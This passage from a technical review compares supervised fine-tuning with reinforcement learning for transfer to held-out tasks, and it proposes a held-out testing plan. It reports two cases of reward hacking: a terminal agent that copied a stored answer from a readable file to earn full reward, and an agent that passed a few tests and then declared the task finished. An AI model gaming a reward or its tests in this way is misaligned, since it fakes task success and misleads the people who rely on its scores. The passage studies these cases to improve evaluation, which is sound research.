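Hou and colleagues also prove that rare methods can produce such a gap in a very simple model. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each solution method, and its prompt contains clues to them mixed with irrelevant words. In the SFT data, method $k$ has probability $p_k$. One method is common, and the probabilities of the others shrink towards zero as $K$ grows.

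On the training questions, both SFT and reinforcement learning end up almost always right. Reinforcement learning spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ answers, because its reward is the same for all of them. The test prompts then contain the clue to only one method, so only one answer is correct. For large $K$, the theorem gives three results:

- After reinforcement learning, the error is at most of order $1/K^3$, whichever methods the test needs.
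- After SFT, the error is equally small if every method the test needs has $p_k\ge 1/\log K$.
- If every method the test needs has $p_k\le 1/K$, SFT is right at most half the time.

With 100 methods, the two thresholds are about 0.22 and 0.01, and the theorem doesn't cover methods in between. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most four methods can reach 0.22, so the theorem never shows that SFT matches reinforcement learning on all 100. Collecting more solutions from the same source doesn't change how common a method is, although it makes the data more likely to include a rare method for a given question.

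The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model has a single attention layer, the part of a language model that determines which words in the prompt matter. Its output layer is fixed and connects each clue with the right answer. All the words have unrelated representations, prompts are very long compared with $K$, and training consists of one large update from zero. Reinforcement learning maximises the exact average reward, without sampling. Real GRPO learns only from the rollouts it samples, so it may never try a rare method, let alone learn all methods equally. The theorem shows how unbalanced demonstrations could hurt SFT, but not how much of the gap in real models they explain.

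### Tool calls across six model sizes

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared the methods on the same examples over a much wider range of models. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three collections of tool-calling examples (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and on a mixture of all three. Every xLAM example needs at least one call, and more than half need several at once. In ToolACE, 56% of examples need no call, and in Glaive, which consists mostly of longer conversations, 73% need none. Before splitting the data, they removed near-duplicates, which made up 58.5% of Glaive. Each collection supplied 1,000 test questions.

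SFT used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. The GRPO reward gave a weight of 0.2 to a readable list of calls, 0.3 to the right tool names and 0.5 to the right arguments, and subtracted 0.1 for each surplus call. If the reference had no call, the reward was 1 for making none and 0 otherwise. The test results came from the same scoring function but count only exact matches, so a single call with the right tool and one of two arguments correct earns 0.75 in training and 0 in the test.

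On test questions from the collection used in training, SFT was best in 15 of 18 cases, GRPO in two and SFT followed by GRPO in one. In the other 54 cases, GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and the combination in six. But 18 of those 54 used models trained on the mixture of examples from all three collections, so they don't really test transfer. In the remaining 36, where the test collection was absent from training, GRPO was best in 25, SFT in eight and the combination in two, and GRPO and SFT tied in one.

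Averages over the six model sizes, calculated from the published scores, show how large the differences were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | xLAM | 73.7% | 87.8% | 83.2% |
| ToolACE | ToolACE | 26.0% | 30.5% | 27.0% |
| Glaive | Glaive | 44.1% | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0% | 25.8% | 28.2% |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
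| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1% | 43.8% | 44.3% |
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7% | 64.8% | 76.5% |
| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0% | 23.2% | 28.0% |

GRPO scores an average of 1.4 points higher than SFT across the 36 transfer cases, but both average below the untrained models, GRPO by 0.6 points and SFT by 2.0. GRPO often beats SFT because it usually leaves scores on the other tasks unchanged or raises them slightly, while SFT more often lowers them slightly.

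GRPO can sharply lower a model's score. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on ToolACE with GRPO cut its xLAM score from 76.6% to 41.4%, while SFT on the same data left it at 75.5%. GRPO on ToolACE also cost the smallest model 19 points and the largest 21, but the other three sizes improved. Laskar and colleagues don't explain these results. GRPO on Glaive raised the xLAM score at every size, even though Glaive has more examples without a tool call than ToolACE and xLAM always needs one. This suggests that the losses didn't come simply from models learning not to call tools.

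GRPO had also done little for the ToolACE scores of the three models that got worse on xLAM, which was a warning sign. Those scores changed by +0.7, −2.6 and +0.2 points, while the three models that improved on xLAM had gained between 1.1 and 3.3 points on ToolACE. The first three look like training runs that went badly in general, and repeating them with other seeds would show how common that is. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Glaive with SFT also cut its xLAM score, from 68.1% to 43.5%.

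SFT's lead on the trained collections seems to depend on LoRA. At 4 billion parameters, the researchers also ran SFT on all the model's weights, and it scored below GRPO on all three collections:

| Collection (4B model) | SFT with LoRA | SFT on all weights | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 88.0% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| ToolACE | 30.4% | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Glaive | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.1% |

The paper describes LoRA only for SFT, so GRPO apparently updated all the weights. Running GRPO with LoRA would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of limiting the weight updates. The comparison also does not account for compute, and GRPO used much more of it per example.

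### What is left after matching

None of these studies matches data, prompts, checkpoints and compute at once. Chu and colleagues matched compute but used fixed prompts and compared only late checkpoints. Hou and colleagues matched the number of solutions most carefully and found almost no gap on other tasks. The collapse to 1.3% is therefore a reason for caution about SFT on narrow, repetitive demonstrations, but not evidence that imitation in general can only memorise.

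The evidence supports a smaller difference. With one reference per question and no special care over the data, reinforcement learning is less likely than SFT to harm performance on other tasks, while SFT often does better on the training task. In the tool-calling results, the average difference on other tasks is between one and two points, far less than the effect of choosing a different training collection.

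Matching the data also hides part of what reinforcement learning contributes, because the demonstrations that let SFT catch up came from models trained with reinforcement learning, both in Lin and colleagues' experiments and in Hou and colleagues' best datasets. A trainer with only final answers needs a way to generate solutions to imitate, which reinforcement learning provides. Once a trained policy exists, imitating its varied solutions may pass on the gains to other models with less compute than training each one with reinforcement learning.

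## What decides whether gains reach held-out tasks

Whether gains carry over to other tasks depends on more than the choice of training collection. Other experiments vary the model's preparation before reinforcement learning, the range of tasks, the number and accuracy of the references, and the strictness of the reward. The model's preparation seems to matter most, partly because the model already had much of the ability that reinforcement learning appears to teach.

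### What the model can already do

A terminal agent is a language model that types commands into a computer, reads the output and continues until it declares the task finished. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this. Its reward came from test programs, many of which compare the agent's files with a stored answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers gave copies of the model different SFT data:

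- The narrow set had 13,600 recorded sessions, mostly of finding and writing files. The agent almost never ran Python or installed software in them.
- The diverse set had 78,000 sessions from more sources, and these did include such skills.
- The small diverse set was a random sample of 13,600 sessions from the diverse set.

After SFT, the narrow and small diverse models had similar average scores on four benchmarks from outside the training collection, so those scores gave no reason to prefer either model. After the same reinforcement learning, the small diverse model scored well above the narrow one. Their SFT sets were the same size, so the difference came from the sets' content. A fourth copy, which had no SFT, scored lowest after reinforcement learning.

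Yao and colleagues propose that SFT teaches the agent individual skills and reinforcement learning teaches it when to use them. They labelled test sessions for 60 skills and found that those that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare afterwards. The agent's habits, such as repeating commands, predicted success better than its skills did. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a classifier using 12 habits ranked the solved one higher 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for a classifier using skills.

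A habit that predicts success doesn't necessarily cause it. Checking the work before finishing was the best single predictor of success, but rewarding it made the agent check more often without raising its scores. Penalising repeated commands did raise scores.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that a model's earlier training determined how much it could gain from reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics prompts, using either full worked reasoning or only the final solutions. They then ran reinforcement learning with only eight training questions, with 70% of the reference answers wrong, or with no reference answers. After fine-tuning on solutions only, the model stayed level or got worse in all three conditions. After fine-tuning on worked reasoning, it improved modestly with eight questions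 and with no reference answers. It did well in all three conditions only when the researchers had first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

The worked reasoning contained about four times as many tokens as the solutions. The researchers call both amounts negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining, but some models skipped that pretraining, and for them some of the benefit may come from training on more tokens.

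### Variety of training tasks

Variety mattered much less during reinforcement learning itself. Yao and colleagues sorted their training tasks into eight domains, trained models on all or some of the domains, and tested the models on about 300 held-out tasks from the same collection. One run used only two domains, debugging and systems.

| Training domains | All held-out tasks | Debugging | Systems | Data | Numerical |
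|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 32.3% | 43.5% | 26.2% | 29.2% | 45.5% |
| Two | 49.2% | 52.2% | 46.4% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Four | 53.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 69.7% |
| Six | 55.2% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 50.8% | 63.6% |
| Eight | 53.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 69.7% |

In the two-domain run, the six untrained domains gained an average of 17.2 points, slightly more than the 14.5 points for the two trained ones. A model trained on all eight domains solved only about 15 more tasks than the one trained on two. Even that difference may not be due to the variety of domains, because the two-domain run used about 800 training tasks and the full set had 3,500.

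The held-out tasks have the same generator, format and style of testing as the training tasks, so the experiment shows transfer between subjects but not to another benchmark.

### Amount and accuracy of the supervision

Rahman and colleagues varied the number of training questions from 8 to 2,048, using GRPO and an exact-match reward. The table shows the percentage-point gains from training on eight questions, measured up to the step where the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum. MATH-500 tests mathematics and SCP-Hard tests science.

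| Model | Eight questions in | Steps to 99% | MATH-500 | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | +29.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | +10.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | +25.3 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | +32.3 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | +7.3 | +1.8 |

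Runs with 2,048 questions were usually no more than two or three points ahead at the step where the eight-question run levelled off. This comparison favours the small set, since the larger runs may still have been improving. Llama needed at least 512 questions to generalise well.

To test the effect of wrong references, the researchers replaced some references with the model's own most common wrong answer. With 30% of references wrong, most results were close to those with correct references. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama got worse when 50% or more were wrong, as did a Qwen model trained on generated graph puzzles. In mathematics, Llama's training reward followed almost the same curve at every noise level, so the reward could not be used to detect that the model was learning wrong answers.

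They also tried two rewards without references. One rewarded the model for being confident, and accuracy collapsed in every setting. The other rewarded it for agreeing with the most common answer in its group. This helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the small model with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed as it learned to give the same output every time.

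Two signs seemed to predict transfer. In models that generalised, the training reward rose slowly, and another language model judged that the reasoning supported the final answer. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so variety did not predict transfer. The table only partly supports the first sign, because Qwen2.5-1.5B's training reward levelled off much sooner than the mathematical version's, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B gained more on MATH-500. With so few models, either sign could also result from some other difference between Qwen and Llama.

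Faulty references are common in generated tasks. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 inspect about 14,400 tasks from the public TMax collection, and it found a defect in more than 60%. In one task, the stored answer was 0.664815 but the task's formula gives 0.664799, so a correct solution earned 0. In another, the agent had to recover text from a video. The agent's own attempt was only 37% similar to the reference, so it copied the stored answer from a file it could read and earned full reward.

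Training on 3,500 random TMax tasks raised the average on the four outside benchmarks from 12.5 to 17.7. Training on 3,500 filtered tasks raised it to 19.4, but that run also penalised repeated commands, so filtering may account for only part of the extra 1.7 points. The filter also missed defects. When a second model rechecked 15 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed, it passed only six.

### Strictness of the reward

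In an earlier experiment with a different collection, TermiGen, Yao and colleagues gave partial credit:

$$r = 0.5\times(\text{share of tests passed}) + 0.5\times(\text{1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0}).$$

An agent that passes three of four tests earns 0.375, and one that passes all four earns 1. When training started from the narrow SFT model, the training reward and the scores on held-out TermiGen tasks both rose, but scores on the outside benchmarks fell below their starting level. The agent's sessions also became shorter. The researchers read the sessions and found that the agent was passing some of the tests and then declaring the task finished.

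The held-out TermiGen tasks couldn't reveal this, because they rewarded the same shortcut. By the researchers' criteria, about half of the TermiGen tasks also had tests that an agent could pass without solving the task, and only 10% of the tasks had no defect.

When training started from the diverse SFT model and only the reward changed, scores on the outside benchmarks improved under both partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit was not harmful in itself. As with SQL queries, partial credit matters most in groups where no rollout fully succeeds. A model that can't install software or run Python will produce many such groups, so it gets more practice at passing the easy tests and stopping. A stricter reward would reduce that risk but give the model little to learn from. Preparing the model better before reinforcement learning avoids this trade-off.

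### Does the reference teach anything?

Training on eight science questions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics score by 32.3 points, about as much as training on eight mathematics questions did (32.1). Eight science questions can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably brought out ability the model already had, for example by getting it to put its answer in the requested box. The Qwen models in that comparison had no instruction tuning and the Llama model did, so Qwen may also have had more to gain from learning the format.

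The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025). As Rahman and colleagues summarise it, random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, but the effect often didn't carry over from one model family to another. It also doesn't hold for every task, since the random-reward run in *BLEUBERI* produced no such gain in instruction following.

Contamination could produce the same pattern. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's pretraining data, any training that makes its output more consistent may help it reproduce the memorised answers. The score then rises on questions not used in reinforcement learning, even though the model is no better at solving new ones. Testing on questions written after the model's release can separate the two explanations. Understated starting scores also make any later gain look larger.

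In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested how much a model gains from becoming more confident alone. Sharpening raises the probability of each response to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.2. With $\alpha=2$, the right answer falls to 0.24 and the more likely wrong one rises to 0.66. Sharpening helps only when the right answer is already among the most likely, whereas a correctness reward can raise its probability whatever its rank.

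A single formula covers both methods. Training with a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the sharpened starting model has the ideal result

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

Setting $r$ to zero leaves pure sharpening. The researchers also tried full sharpening, which rewards a response for being probable under the starting model and has no penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on three competitions:

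| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5% | 27.6% | 9.4% |
| Full sharpening, final checkpoint | 12.0% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Full sharpening, stopped early | 35.4% | 28.5% | 13.6% |
| Mild sharpening ($\alpha=1.25$), final checkpoint | 35.2% | 28.3% | 15.3% |
| Exact-match reward, final checkpoint | 40.9% | 32.2% | 16.6% |

Full sharpening collapsed because every extra token lowers the probability of a response, so the policy learned to write very short ones. When the researchers fixed the response length for a smaller model, the collapse disappeared.

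Training with the exact-match reward gave the highest scores on all three tests. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening alone can't explain the gains from a task reward, though it can explain a good part of them. In their results, mild sharpening, which used no references, achieved half of the gain on AIME 2024 and most of it on HMMT. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the exact-match reward's remaining lead of one to six points is modest evidence of a further benefit. Shorter responses may also explain some of the improvement under both methods, since training cut off any response at 4,096 tokens, possibly before its answer.

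On easier questions, a model may not need training. Qwen2.5-3B scored 58.3% on MATH-500 before training and 66.9% after training with the exact-match reward. The untrained model reached 69.2% with beam search, which looks for a highly probable response. Llama-3.2-3B, however, scored higher with training (51.5%) than with the best search method without training (46.3%). The reference therefore adds most when the model doesn't already give the right answer a high probability. Even then, it may be raising the probability of solutions that the model could already produce occasionally.

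### New relations and longer chains

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task for which they could generate new problems, which rules out memorised test questions. Each prompt describes a line of people with statements in random order, such as "James is in front of Andrew", then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem also has a version that rewords some statements, for example changing "James is in front of Andrew" to "Andrew is behind James".

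The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 19 other relations, such as taller and shorter, using lines of 16 to 128 people. The test used new relations and lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Guessing would score 50%. "Same answer" is how often the model gave the same answer to both versions.

| Training | Front/behind, original | Front/behind, reworded | Front/behind, same answer | Twelve new relations, original | Twelve new relations, same answer |
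|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 53.3% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| SFT on six relations | 56.4% | 55.0% | 56.6% | – | – |
| GRPO, seed 42 | 81.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% | 87.6% | 83.5% |
| GRPO, seed 43 | 78.1% | 76.7% | 67.3% | 87.9% | 81.3% |

The SFT model perfectly answered questions about the relations it had trained on but barely improved on "front" and "behind". The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

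Jiang and Zhai disclose that they featured seed 42 in their main results because it had the higher "same answer" average on the twelve held-out relations. This means the relations helped choose the model and were no longer a fully independent test. Jiang and Zhai published both runs, so readers can see that the choice has little effect on the twelve-relation averages and that seed 43 is slightly more accurate. On front and behind, however, seed 42 looks six points more consistent than seed 43.

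The gains did not extend to much longer lines. With 256 people or more, in the seed 42 run, the model gave the two versions the same answer slightly less often than chance. A longer line doesn't require more reasoning steps, because the statement about a person at the end shows which end it is. The model may therefore be failing to find the relevant statement in a long prompt.

This experiment also suggests that the references taught the model to use information it had already computed. Only 28 of the 600 training steps with seed 42 contained a group with differing rewards, so the model could learn only from those steps. On short front-and-behind problems, the untrained model answered "yes" 96% of the time, although a simple classifier could predict the correct answer from its internal activations almost perfectly. After GRPO, the model answered "yes" 64% of the time and got 87.5% of the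 problems right. A bonus for consistency across wordings made no difference because GRPO's rescaling cancelled it.

### A plan for held-out testing

Trainers should fix the test sets before training begins:

1. **A selection set** for choosing checkpoints, seeds and reward weights. Its scores don't count as held-out results.
2. **New questions from the training source**, which show whether the model learned the trained task.
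3. **Another dataset for the same task**, with a different author or generator and a different scoring program.
4. **The same task with changed wording, order or rules.** In one of the experiments by Jiang and Zhai, a generator accidentally listed the names in the order of the line. A model trained on this data scored almost 100% on new problems from the same generator, even with 2,048 people. Once the researchers shuffled the names, it scored 62%.
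5. **A different task**, chosen in advance for the kind of transfer the trainer hopes to claim.

At least one test set should contain questions written or generated after the starting model's release. Trainers should also remove close copies of test questions from the SFT and reinforcement-learning data.

The reference-based run then needs three baselines with the same prompt, answer extractor and decoding. The first is the starting model, scored with random sampling, with its most probable output and, where answers are short, by majority vote over several samples. The second is SFT on the same references. The third is reinforcement learning for the same number of steps with a random or format-only reward. The format-only reward is usually harder to beat because it captures the benefit of learning the answer format. Each trained baseline needs several seeds. A general claim also needs a second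 model family, since Qwen and Llama responded so differently to weak rewards.

| Pattern of results | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| New questions improve, other sets fall | The policy learned a quirk of the source or a flaw in its verifier | Read high-scoring outputs, then repair the tests or broaden the SFT data |
| The format-only or random reward gains as much | The gain doesn't depend on the references | Test for format effects and use fresh questions |
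| Majority vote on the starting model does as well | Training mainly made the model choose its favourite answer more often | Test on questions where the favourite answer is wrong |
| SFT does as well on every set | The references help, but the reward adds nothing measurable | Use whichever method takes less compute |
| Old benchmarks improve, fresh ones don't | Contamination, or a difference in difficulty | Compare old and new questions of equal difficulty |
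| One model family improves, the other doesn't | The gain depends on earlier training | Try broader SFT before changing the reward |
| The reference-based run beats every baseline on fresh and changed sets | The reference contributes something that transfers | Repeat with new seeds and a more distant task |

In an invented example, the starting model scores 40% on another dataset, the format-only run 47%, SFT 49% and the reference-based run 52%. The reference-based run gains 12 points over the starting model, but only five of those points depend on rewarding correct answers, and its lead over SFT is three points.
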